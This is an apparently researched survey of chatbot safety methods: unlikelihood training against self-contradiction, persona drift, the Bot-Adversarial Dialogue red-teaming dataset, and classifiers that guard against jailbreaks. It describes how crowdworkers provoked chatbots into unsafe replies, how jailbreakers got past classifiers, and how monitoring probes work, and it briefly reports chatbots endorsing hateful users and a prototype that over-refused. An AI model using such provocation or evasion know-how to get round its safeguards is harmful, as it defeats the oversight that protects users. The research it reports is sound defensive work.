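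There is some evidence from larger networks, though it concerns dull replies. In *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) applied He and Glass's method to Transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers and got long, incoherent replies. Human judges rated replies from the team's own method more fluent than these in 91% of comparisons. They rated them more fluent than an untreated Transformer's replies in only 15%, and most of those comparisons were ties, so negative training had clearly reduced fluency.

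They noticed that some replies began with a stock phrase and continued with nonsense. Each of these replies was unique, so it escaped a penalty aimed at frequent replies. The damage was much smaller when they used beam search with a length penalty. They had an interest in their method doing well, and the version for insults uses a different rule for choosing what to penalise. Still, the result suggests that the small effect on conversation in the original experiments may not carry over to other networks.

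More recent methods avoid the fixed list. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) start from a set of messages and train a second language model to find bad replies to them, whereas He and Glass started from the replies and searched for messages. A reward model, which scores replies according to human preferences, determines which replies are bad. Training then lowers the log-probability of these replies alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

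In a small test with replies of at most two tokens, ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced swearing but then almost stopped improving, because the model rarely produced a swear word that training could penalise. When the second model supplied bad replies, the probability of swearing kept falling, and the average score was nearly the same. Zhao and colleagues also found a better balance between improving average quality and avoiding very bad replies in chatbots of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, although each training step took roughly twice as much computation.

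## Unlikelihood training against self-contradiction, 2019–2020

Almost any sentence can contradict something the speaker said earlier. "I love running" is a good reply unless the speaker has just said that they dislike it. A fixed list of bad sentences, like the one He and Glass used, therefore does not help prevent self-contradiction. Training needs pairs, each made of an earlier statement and a reply that contradicts it. In November 2018, researchers at New York University and Facebook released a large set of such pairs. A year later, Li and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the dataset, combined it with the unlikelihood loss.

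### How sentence pairs become good and bad replies

The dataset is called Dialogue NLI, after natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built it from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between invented personas like those in ConvAI2. Workers labelled single sentences rather than hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. For each of 10,832 persona sentences, a worker recorded the main fact in three parts, so that "I have a pet dog" became (I, have_pet, dog). Software attached the same facts to lines of conversation that seemed to mention them, and a set of rules then labelled the sentence pairs.

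A pair of sentences is entailing if both express the same fact. It is neutral if the facts differ but can both be true of one person, such as owning a car and keeping pets, or if one sentence is small talk. It is contradicting if the facts clash, as when someone has three sisters in one sentence and four in the other.

Two sentences count as a contradiction if the same person is unlikely to say both, so "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor". The rules mislabel some pairs. When three workers checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, a majority agreed with the label for only 75% of them.

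Welleck and colleagues trained a classifier on the 310,110 training pairs and added it to a chatbot that picks its replies from a list of existing sentences. The classifier moved candidates down the list if they contradicted the persona. In tests on topics such as the speaker's possessions and pets, where a third of the candidates were contradictions, it reduced the share of contradictory replies from 32.5% to 9%.

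That method leaves the chatbot unchanged. Li and colleagues wanted to change the probabilities inside a chatbot that writes its own replies, so they turned the pairs into training examples. The second sentence of an entailing or neutral pair becomes a good reply to the first, which the chatbot learns through ordinary likelihood training. The second sentence of a contradicting pair becomes a bad reply, and training applies the unlikelihood loss to it, multiplied by the weight α. The two-sentence version of the data has about 310,000 good replies and 110,000 bad ones.

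One speaker in the data loves watching baseball and basketball but does not like running. For this speaker, "I despise running" is a good reply and "I love running" is a bad one. The penalty lowers the probability of every token in the bad reply, including "I" and "running", which also appear in the good reply. He and Glass had to exempt common words from their penalty. Li and colleagues exempted none, but training on the good replies raises the probability of the shared words in the same context where the penalty lowers it.

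Suppose that after a certain message every training reply starts with "I", and there are r good replies for each bad one. The good replies push the score of "I" up by r(1 − p) and the bad one pushes it down by αp, so these balance when p = r / (r + α). With α at 1 and nearly three good replies to each bad one, the probability of "I" settles at about 0.74, which is lower than it should be but still high. No good reply in this context contains "love", so the probability of that word keeps falling.

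### What training changed

The chatbot was a Transformer with eight encoder and eight decoder layers, pre-trained on Reddit and fine-tuned on ConvAI2. Before the unlikelihood training, the word "not" had almost no effect on the model. The table gives each reply's perplexity and, in brackets, its inverse, the average probability per token.

| Earlier statement | Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
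| Does not like running | "I love running" | 25.5 (3.9%) | 226.9 (0.4%) |
| Does not like running | "I despise running" | 29.9 (3.3%) | 9.4 (10.6%) |
| Likes running | "I love running" | 26.2 (3.8%) | 3.1 (32%) |
| Likes running | "I despise running" | 42.8 (2.3%) | 247.1 (0.4%) |

At first, the network assigned "I love running" about the same probability whether the preceding text described a speaker who liked running or one who didn't. After training, the sentence's tokens were on average more than seventy times as probable when the speaker liked running.

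These examples were selected, and the average results are less striking. Li and colleagues tested the chatbot on two tasks. In the two-sentence task, it receives only the first sentence of a pair. In the full-dialogue task, it receives a persona and the conversation so far, with the relevant statement somewhere in them. For both tasks, they counted how often the chatbot assigned lower perplexity to a good reply than to a contradicting one. Guessing would give 50%.

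| | Two sentences, before | Two sentences, after | Full dialogue, before | Full dialogue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradicting replies | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Perplexity of replies with the same fact | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral reply beats contradiction | 18% | 78% | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Same-fact reply beats contradiction | 41% | 85% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
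| Perplexity on ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

In the two-sentence task, the original chatbot gave the tokens of a contradicting reply an average probability of 8%, against 2.7% for a neutral one. Li and colleagues suggest that contradictions scored well because they repeat many words from the first sentence. The 18% win rate for neutral replies makes the chatbot look worse than it was, because these replies often change the subject, and a chatbot should give an abrupt change of subject a low probability. When the good reply repeated the fact and came from the same original conversation, it beat the contradiction 72% of the time before training and 96% afterward.

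Training cut the average token probability of a contradiction from 8% to 0.4% in the two-sentence task, making a ten-token contradiction about ten trillion times less probable. In full dialogues the average fell only from 2.8% to 1.6%, making a ten-token contradiction about 300 times less probable. The contradiction was still more probable than the neutral reply 30% of the time. Full dialogues are much closer to real use, so their results deserve more weight.

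Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9, which means that the average token probability fell from 8.8% to 8.4%. In the two-sentence task, however, good replies that repeated the fact became noticeably less probable, perhaps because they share so many words with the contradictions.

The design leaves some doubt about the penalty's own effect. Li and colleagues compared their model with a baseline trained only on Reddit and ConvAI2, so their model was also trained on 310,000 good replies that the baseline lacked. They report no model trained on the good replies without the penalty. The good replies seem unlikely to have made contradictions twenty times less probable per token, but they may explain part of the improvement in full dialogues.

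The test sentences also reveal some information about the correct labels. Welleck and colleagues trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, and it chose the right label out of three 51.5% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. A chatbot could therefore do somewhat better on the test by learning which sentences tend to be contradictions, regardless of what came before them.

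### From scoring replies to writing them

Li and colleagues supplied every reply in these tests. They did not count contradictions in replies the chatbot wrote itself, although they used human judges in the same paper's experiments on repetition and word frequency. The tests could therefore miss some contradictions, since a chatbot might give "I love running" a tiny probability and still write "I ran ten miles this morning".

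Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) made the same criticism in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, and called the experiment "a preliminary study". Jason Weston of Facebook worked on both papers. Nie and colleagues thought Dialogue NLI was too narrow because its rules cover only personal facts, so they collected a new dataset called DECODE. Crowdworkers read part of an existing conversation and continued it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They wrote 17,713 such conversations, and three other workers confirmed the contradiction in each of the 4,121 that Nie and colleagues kept for development and testing.

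The team also had people talk to a range of chatbots, sometimes with instructions to provoke a contradiction. One chatbot said it was a stay-at-home mom, then said it had no children yet when the user asked how many it had. Dialogue NLI's method of swapping one fact for another would not produce this example, because being a stay-at-home mom and having no children are different facts that contradict each other only by implication.

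On a balanced set of 764 such conversations, a contradiction detector trained on DECODE was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the same detector trained on Dialogue NLI. Li and colleagues' chatbot had learned from Dialogue NLI, the narrower dataset, so it had probably not been trained on many of the contradictions that chatbots produce.

Some of the chatbots in these conversations had undergone unlikelihood training, but Nie and colleagues report no separate contradiction rate for them. They tested a different remedy on BST 2.7B, having the chatbot write several candidate replies and using the detector to choose the one least likely to be a contradiction. With beam search, human judges found contradictions in 38.3% of replies without the detector and 32.0% with it. These rates are far higher than in normal use because half of the test messages came from points where the chatbot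 had already contradicted itself. The ten candidates from beam search were often slight rewordings of one another, so when one was a contradiction, the rest usually were too.

Sampling produced more varied candidates, and the detector then flagged only 1.1% of the chosen replies. Human judges still found contradictions in 25.6% of them, down from 31.8% without the detector. The contradictions that remained after choosing replies by the detector's score were mostly ones the detector misses. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' scores, because their test pairs came from the same rules as their training pairs.

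### Chatbots that mistake themselves for the other speaker

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), at Facebook, tried unlikelihood training on freely written replies to reduce one kind of self-contradiction. In *Am I Me or You?*, they fine-tuned BlenderBot on conversations from LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game in which each speaker has a character. The chatbot sometimes took on its partner's character. In one conversation, it was playing a guest who meets a thief in a barn, but it said that it was the thief and had come to steal. Human judges found this mistake in 6.45% of its replies and about 35% of its conversations.

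During training, the chatbot generated replies and a classifier predicted which character was speaking. When the classifier named the wrong character, Shuster and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss to the tokens that had caused the error. They tried penalising only the token that contributed most to the error, and then all the tokens that contributed. Because the chatbot had generated the penalised replies itself, the method avoided the main weakness of a fixed set of bad replies.

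| | Replies with mistaken identity, by human judges | Replies in character, by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot fine-tuned on LIGHT | 6.45% | 87.6% |
| Unlikelihood on the most misleading token | 7.13% | 87.5% |
| Unlikelihood on all misleading tokens | 10.51% | 88.1% |
| Best combination of other methods | 2.23% | 95.2% |
| Humans | 1.34% | 92.7% |

Neither version helped. Each figure for a chatbot comes from 100 conversations, so the difference between 6.45% and 7.13% could easily be chance, but the rise to 10.51% is less likely to be. Perplexity and word overlap with human replies also got slightly worse. The version that penalised all misleading tokens scored slightly better on the classifier than no penalty, so an automatic test alone would not have shown the damage.

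Shuster and colleagues suspect that the penalty left too many other tokens that could lead to the same mistake. For example, a model trained to avoid "thief" can still use "robber". The result shows that a chatbot can keep making a mistake after unlikelihood training against it. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who worked on different faults and had good replies as well as bad ones.

Having the decoder process the character's description again for each token did help. In the ordinary model, the decoder gave almost no weight to the characters' names. Combining the repeated processing with a classifier that chose among finished replies reduced the error rate to 2.23%. The team also trained a version of the chatbot to identify the speaker, and it picked the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time. Yet it mistook its own identity in 10% of its replies, so having this information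 in the network did not ensure that the replies reflected it.

According to *MoCoRP* (2025), a later model, BoB, understood personas better after unlikelihood training on non-dialogue inference data. The 2022 tests of Director, a chatbot with a built-in classifier, also included contradiction.

### Self-contradiction in recent chatbots

Recent language models are far larger and can process a whole conversation, but they still sometimes fail to act on what they have said or agreed to. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models from earlier in 2026 a standing rule, such as a persona to keep or a format to follow, and tested them over twelve turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro both kept the rule and completed the task in 62.4% of tests, while the other six models averaged about 96%. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked in a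 separate copy of the conversation, so having the information was not enough to make it follow the rule, as with the LIGHT chatbot that could identify characters.

Models become less consistent with their personas as conversations get longer. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play characters such as HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. The models' replies gradually became more like those they give without a persona, especially when the user was asking for practical help. *OSPD* (2026), which introduces a training method for keeping personas consistent, reports that after 60 turns a model may contradict statements it made 40 or more turns earlier. It attributes this to the limit on how much text a model can read, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the conversations in *Persistent Personas?* were well within each model's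 limit.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models over conversations of up to 15 turns. It found that the models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, even though the simulated users were not trying to break the persona.

Users who push against established facts get contradictions much sooner. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate interactive stories while another model played a difficult character, such as one who tries to skip ahead in the plot. In a typical failure, a character walks through a door the narrator has described as locked. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a detected conflict in only 42% of stories. Contradictions of established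 facts ended 40% to 68% of runs, depending on the model.

The closest recent equivalent of the 2020 tests is *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 63 people and eight groups of artificial personas. Most of its 50 questions followed up on earlier answers, and a language model checked each answer against the previous ones. One persona described itself as a retired school librarian and later said that it worked at an elementary school.

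People's answers were free of contradictions 94% of the time, compared with 75% for personas on the commercial service Character.ai. Five systems built on Gemini 3 Flash scored between 88% and 98%, and four of them did better than the people. But they gave substantive answers to only 38% to 74% of the questions, compared with 86% for people, and it is easier to avoid contradictions when saying less.

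Training for consistency can run into the same problem. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used another language model to judge whether each reply fitted the persona, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it did. They report that inconsistency fell by more than 55%. When Kim and colleagues questioned the trained model, 96% of its answers were free of contradictions, but only 20% were substantive, and many had nothing to do with the question. They did not test the model before this training, so the training may not be the cause. The model was also trained to play patients, students and chat partners, which is a different task from answering 50 questions about a biography.

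## A safety classifier trained on attempts to provoke the chatbot, 2020–2021

Negative training changes the probabilities inside a chatbot. Developers can instead leave the chatbot unchanged and have a second model, a safety classifier, check the messages going in and out. In 2020 such classifiers had mostly learned from insults that people write to other people, but people treat machines differently. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies suggesting that users abuse a chatbot without provocation in about one conversation in ten. The paper is the conference version of work that Xu and colleagues released in 2020. They paid people to provoke chatbots and trained a classifier on the resulting conversations, which they named the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset.

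### Collecting the provocations

In each conversation, a crowdworker and a chatbot exchanged 14 messages, with the worker writing first. The worker had to keep the conversation natural while trying to goad the chatbot into an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker guessed how many people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. At least three other workers then labelled every message as safe or as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or some other kind of offence.

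A chatbot's reply counted as unsafe if the worker in the conversation thought at least half the population would object, or if at least half of all its raters marked it unsafe. The raters often disagreed about whether a message was offensive. Their agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is normal for this kind of labelling, but it means even a very good classifier will not match the labels exactly.

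The dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. The chatbot gave at least one offensive reply in roughly four out of five conversations.

Workers tended to start by swearing, which existing classifiers already caught, so these conversations were of little use for training a new one. Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics, after which the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages and the chatbots wrote more of them. The new instructions raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 20% according to independent raters' labels, but doubled them according to the workers' own labels, perhaps because workers were more inclined to judge that they had succeeded.

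Open hostility still worked, though. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

Workers also got better at provoking unsafe replies with practice, both from one conversation to the next and within a single conversation. Each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%, which compounds to a fivefold increase in the odds between the chatbot's first reply and its last. Xu and colleagues think workers were discovering the weaknesses of the particular chatbot. Part of the increase may arise simply because these chatbots copy from the conversation, and a longer hostile conversation gives them more to copy.

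The workers who came back for more conversations had been unusually successful in their first one. This made the collection more efficient, and much of BAD therefore comes from people who are good at provoking chatbots.

### From attacking a classifier to attacking a chatbot

Facebook researchers had used a similar method in 2019, called "Build it Break it Fix it", but it targeted a classifier. Workers wrote offensive messages that they hoped the classifier would label safe, and the researchers retrained it on the ones that fooled it. This produced 16,000 examples and a more robust classifier. The examples were all single messages written by people, so they include no chatbot replies to provocation.

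For BAD, Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer classifier on the new conversations together with the older data. They scored it by its F1 on offensive messages, which combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100. This F1 is unrelated to the word-overlap F1 used for chatbots' replies.

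| Classifier | F1 on Build it Break it Fix it | F1 on BAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 classifier, reading the conversation | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| New classifier, without BAD | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| The same, plus automatically labelled conversations | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| New classifier with BAD, reading one message | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| New classifier with BAD, reading the conversation | 83.9 | 80.8 |

A classifier could therefore do well on messages written to fool classifiers and still miss much of the offensive content in conversations with chatbots. Training on BAD fixed most of this problem but lowered the score on the older test by two points.

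Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial nature of the data mattered most, because the classifier scored 78.3 even without the conversation history. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, since BAD was also the only training data that contained chatbots' replies, and it came from the same workers and chatbots as the test. They report no classifier trained on friendly conversations with the same chatbots, which would have helped separate these explanations.

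Conversation history added only 2.5 points. The classifier did best when it read each message along with the three before it, but it came to depend on those earlier messages. On the validation data, its F1 fell from 80.6 to 67.9 when it received only the latest message. A classifier trained on single messages scored 76.6 under the same conditions.

### Why the conversation matters

The small gain from conversation history is surprising, since a chatbot can offend just by agreeing with a hateful user. Baheti and colleagues had human judges read chatbots' replies to 250 Reddit threads that ended in an offensive comment.

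| | Offensive replies | Replies that agree | Replies that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

Among the models the judges rated, BlenderBot was the least offensive and the most likely to agree. It mostly wrote kind, sympathetic replies, and it was just as sympathetic to people who had said something hateful. Fine-tuning on polite conversation may encourage agreement. When Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on safe replies without regard to agreement, an automatic classifier flagged fewer of its replies as offensive (16.0%, down from 29.6%), but the share that agreed rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Fine-tuning on replies that were both safe and neutral reduced offensiveness and agreement.

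Agreement is hard to detect automatically. Baheti and colleagues' best classifier for agreement with the previous comment had an F1 of only 46 out of 100, even though it was given the whole thread. One given just the two comments scored 30. BlenderBot's replies were also unlike the classifiers' training data, and the automatic results for it differed noticeably from the human ones. BAD's gain from history may therefore have been small more because classifiers of the time used context poorly than because context matters little.

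### Putting the classifier around the chatbot

In a two-stage model, the classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's planned reply. If it flags either one, the system sends a stock reply instead. Checking the user's message partly makes up for the classifier's difficulty in detecting replies that agree with offensive messages. It may fail to flag "I know, right?" as endorsing a slur, but if it flags the slur in the user's message, the system still replaces the reply.

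Xu and colleagues wrote two kinds of stock reply, a bland apology for not knowing what to say and a non sequitur offering to change the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random. In one test conversation, a user boasted of making fun of old people, and the system suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan. BST 2.7B on its own had replied that old people are gross. The stock reply becomes part of the conversation history, so the chatbot can continue naturally if the user takes up the new topic.

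Judges found the non sequiturs more engaging than the apology, at least when the researchers trained the chatbot itself to produce them. But Baheti and colleagues object that classifiers raise many false alarms. They would rather have a chatbot that declines to agree, or argues back calmly, than one that breaks off whenever a user's message looks offensive.

### The OK rate and its margin of error

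Xu and colleagues set aside 180 BAD conversations to compare complete systems. Each system wrote one reply to the same excerpt from each conversation, and three people judged whether the reply was safe. The OK rate is the share of replies judged safe. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of conversations. The last column shows how often the system changed the subject when people were simply chatting with it.

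| BST 2.7B with | OK rate | 95% range | Non sequiturs in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 55.0% | 48–62% | none |
| The 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 72–84% | 4.9% |
| The new classifier, without BAD | 87.2% | 82–91% | 2.6% |
| The BAD-trained classifier | 94.4% | 90–97% | 0.3% |
| The BAD-trained classifier and topic avoidance | 96.6% | 93–98% | 4.8% |

The benefit of a classifier is far too large to be due to chance. BST 2.7B gave 81 unsafe replies alone and 10 with the BAD-trained classifier. Raters thought most people would object to only one of those 10, compared with 22 of the 81.

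The evidence that BAD improved the classifier is weaker, since the difference between 87.2% and 94.4% is 13 replies. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. The final increase, from 94.4% to 96.6%, is four replies and could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict which kind of Reddit forum a message came from, and used it to steer the conversation away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating. It interrupts harmless conversations much more often than the safety classifier does, and they preferred to deploy the safety classifier without it.

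The BAD-trained classifier had little effect on how engaging the chatbot was. Judges compared conversations side by side and chose the partner they would rather talk to at length. They chose the version with the classifier 47% of the time and plain BST 2.7B 53% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The test could not have detected a small loss, since even a 45% to 55% split in the same experiment was not significant. The two versions were also nearly identical, because the one with the classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies. The result is reassuring about ordinary conversation, but it doesn't show how users would feel about a chatbot that changes the subject when they raise something difficult.

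The topic-avoidance classifier by itself made the chatbot significantly less engaging, with judges preferring plain BST 2.7B by 63% to 37%. When the researchers combined it with the BAD-trained classifier, judges preferred the combined system to plain BST 2.7B by 51% to 49%. The researchers could not explain the difference. The combined system also changed the subject less often than the topic classifier alone, 4.8% of the time against 8.0%, although a second check should only add interruptions. The two systems had different conversations, so some of these figures probably reflect what people happened to talk about.

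### Nobody had attacked the winner

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which conversations ended up in the test. A larger uncertainty comes from which chatbots the workers were trying to provoke. The 180 conversations consist of 30 attacks on each of six chatbots: BST 2.7B, two versions of it with safety classifiers, two versions trained to give stock replies, and one trained to use fewer gendered words. None of the six used the BAD-trained classifier, because it could not be trained until the workers had produced its data.

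A fixed test gives every system the same provocations, regardless of which workers turn up that day. But it favours a newer system, because 30 of the conversations came from people who were trying to break the older one, which scored 87.2%, and had already adapted to its weaknesses. The BAD-trained system beat the older one by 13 replies. If most of those 13 came from the 30 targeted conversations, much of the advantage would disappear, but the papers don't break the results down this way.

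Workers got better at provoking a particular chatbot over just 14 messages, so a determined user would probably bring the 94.4% down. The live conversations give some idea of how classifiers perform against people who can adapt. These are the shares of offensive replies while workers were collecting the data:

| Chatbot under attack | Offensive replies |
|---|---|
| DialoGPT, with a minimum reply length | 46.6% |
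| BST 2.7B | 29.4% |
| BST 2.7B with the 2019 classifier | 22.4% |
| BST 2.7B with the new classifier, without BAD | 9.9% |

Xu and colleagues warn against relying on these figures because the workers' skill changed during data collection. Still, the figures suggest that the new classifier cut offensive replies by about two thirds, even when people could adapt to it. There is no such figure for the BAD-trained classifier.

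The OK rate is also measured per reply. A 14-message conversation has seven chatbot replies, and if each had an independent 5.6% chance of being unsafe, about a third of hostile conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. This is only a rough estimate, because replies in the same conversation are not independent, but it shows how a chatbot with a high OK rate can still give unsafe replies often if many of its users are hostile.

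The failures the researchers describe contain no offensive words. In one, the chatbot responded to a question about countries by writing that it lived in the United States and hated it there. In another, it gave an undecided answer to a question about violence when it should have simply said no. In both cases the chatbot gave the same reply with and without the classifier, because the classifier flagged neither exchange.

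Cruder hostility is much easier to handle. Xu and colleagues ran a second test with 180 messages from toxic Wikipedia comments, none written to provoke a chatbot. BST 2.7B alone had an OK rate of 67.8%. Every two-stage model scored about 98%, including the one with the 2019 classifier, so BAD made no difference here. BAD is useful against subtler provocations, which are also the ones people can keep inventing.

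All the judgements came from English speakers in the United States. The researchers note that a majority vote may overlook offence to minority groups. A classifier can also pick up biases from its training data, which is a separate problem.

### Input and output classifiers since 2025

Developers of current chatbots still use safety classifiers, though the best-documented recent systems guard against dangerous information rather than insults. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one that Anthropic built for its Claude models to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

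The arrangement resembles the two-stage model of 2020, with one classifier checking the user's message and another checking the reply. The second runs while Claude is still writing. At every token, it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it can stop the reply partway through.

Most of the training data comes from language models instead of crowdworkers. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. It might allow high-school chemistry but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes examples of both, and software rewords and translates them. The developers also have a model invent new attempts to get past the safeguards, much as the BAD workers did.

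Sharma and colleagues had people attack the guarded model itself, which the BAD experiments did not do. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a method of extracting answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' requests, which made it impractical as a product.

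They then built a more practical version and tested it automatically, on attempts of kinds that they had left out of its training.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computation | – | 23.7% |

Claude's own safety training blocked 14% of these attempts, so the classifiers accounted for most of the blocking. The attempts were partly chosen because they got past safety training, so the 14% is a poor guide to how often Claude refuses a plain request for dangerous information.

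The 95%, like the 94.4% for BAD, comes from attempts prepared in advance. People who could adapt their attempts eventually got through. Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of these classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of context that BAD had raised. In the first system, the classifier that checked replies did not see the user's message, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only as an answer to that message. The successor replaced the first system's two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the conversation.

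People attacking the older design found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. They found two in 226,000 attempts against the new design, about half the rate. The difference isn't conclusive because so few weaknesses were found. If the two designs were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about one time in four.

Reading everything in context increased the computation the safeguards needed by 50%, and most of the later work went into reducing it. In the final version, a very simple classifier called a linear probe monitors every exchange. It uses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing the reply, so it adds almost no computation. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. A separate language model then checks those exchanges, and the system combines the two scores.

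This cut the cost of the safeguards to 3.5% of the older design's. If the older design still added about a quarter to the cost of running Claude, the new one adds less than 1%.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the first paper, but their updated version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new design.

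In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, people found one serious weakness but no method that got it to answer all eight test questions in reasonable detail. This is stronger evidence than the 2020 experiments, because the attackers worked on the finished system and could earn money. The comparison covers only the attackers' persistence and payment, though. Whether a reply gives usable instructions for a weapon is a narrower question than whether it is offensive, and people agree on the answer more readily.

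Training also cannot stop people from leaving out a separate classifier. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that anyone who runs an openly released chatbot can omit the safety layer. A company can do the same with its own system. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers guarding against biological weapons were inactive in those chats for 11 months.

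## Filtered training data and substituted safe replies, 2020

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the chatbot itself safer, because a separate safety classifier takes extra computation and people can leave it out. They mostly used the classifier to change the training data, by removing offensive examples, replacing offensive replies with stock ones, or labelling each reply as safe or unsafe. They also tried blocking a list of words as the chatbot generated replies.

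They did not try unlikelihood training, although one of them, Jason Weston, had worked on the 2019 paper that applied it to self-contradiction. Their results therefore can't show whether penalising bad replies works better than removing or replacing them.

### Filtering by utterance and by author

Filtering by utterance drops a training example if the classifier flags either the conversation or the reply to it. Filtering by author drops everything written by anyone whose comments trigger the classifier more than 12% of the time.

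The team applied both filters to the Reddit data used for pre-training, because a chatbot that has learned offensive language there can still use it after fine-tuning on polite conversations. Each filter required training a new model from scratch, so the team used models with 400 million parameters to save computation. The table shows how often an automatic classifier flagged the models' replies to Reddit conversations as offensive.

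| 400M model | Data kept | Flagged after pre-training | Flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 15.9% | not reported |
| Filtered by author | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Filtered by utterance | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

The author filter discarded more than twice as much text as the other filter but was less effective. A person could stay under its threshold even if almost one in eight of their comments was offensive. Xu and colleagues concluded that many people who are usually inoffensive sometimes use toxic language, and that this is enough to affect a model. They did not test the two filters together.

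Neither filter measurably harmed ordinary conversation. Perplexity on ConvAI2 was 17.2 with either filter and 17.3 without one, and generation F1 was slightly higher with each.

The last column matters more for a finished chatbot, and in it filtering by utterance loses its advantage. With 2,000 test conversations, the difference between 6.4% and 6.8% could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that the column has no figure for the unfiltered 400M model. Fine-tuning alone nearly halved the rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter model, so it would probably have lowered the unfiltered 400M model's rate considerably too. Filtering therefore probably helps a finished chatbot less than the drop from 15.9% to 5.8% suggests.

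### Writing a stock reply into the data

Baked-in safety keeps the messages in examples that trigger the classifier but replaces the replies. It leaves other examples unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, the message is "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." Filtering would delete this pair, while baked-in safety replaces the reply with a non sequitur about Party City (a chain of party-supply shops).

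Ordinary likelihood training on the altered data then makes the model less likely to produce the insult only by making it more likely to produce the stock reply.

The method replaces a reply whenever the classifier flags either that reply or the message it answers. As an unwanted side effect, the model learns to change the subject after a harmless question if somebody on Reddit answered it with an insult.

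In the first experiment, with a 400M model, the team replaced half of the flagged replies and discarded the other flagged examples to limit the share of stock replies in the training data. After the model was pre-trained, the classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies to Reddit conversations. But the model changed the subject so often that its F1 on ConvAI2 was 0.072, compared with 0.153 for the unfiltered model.

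Fine-tuning the baked-in model on the usual polite conversations raised F1 to 0.187 but undid the safety training. The share of flagged replies rose to 13.2%, about twice the rate of the filtered models after the same fine-tuning. This is strange because the baked-in model had not learned to imitate the flagged replies either. Xu and colleagues offer no explanation. They solved the problem by mixing stock replies into the fine-tuning data too. A small proportion of them reduced the rate to 6.1%, and three times as many reduced it to 0.2%, with almost no change in F1.

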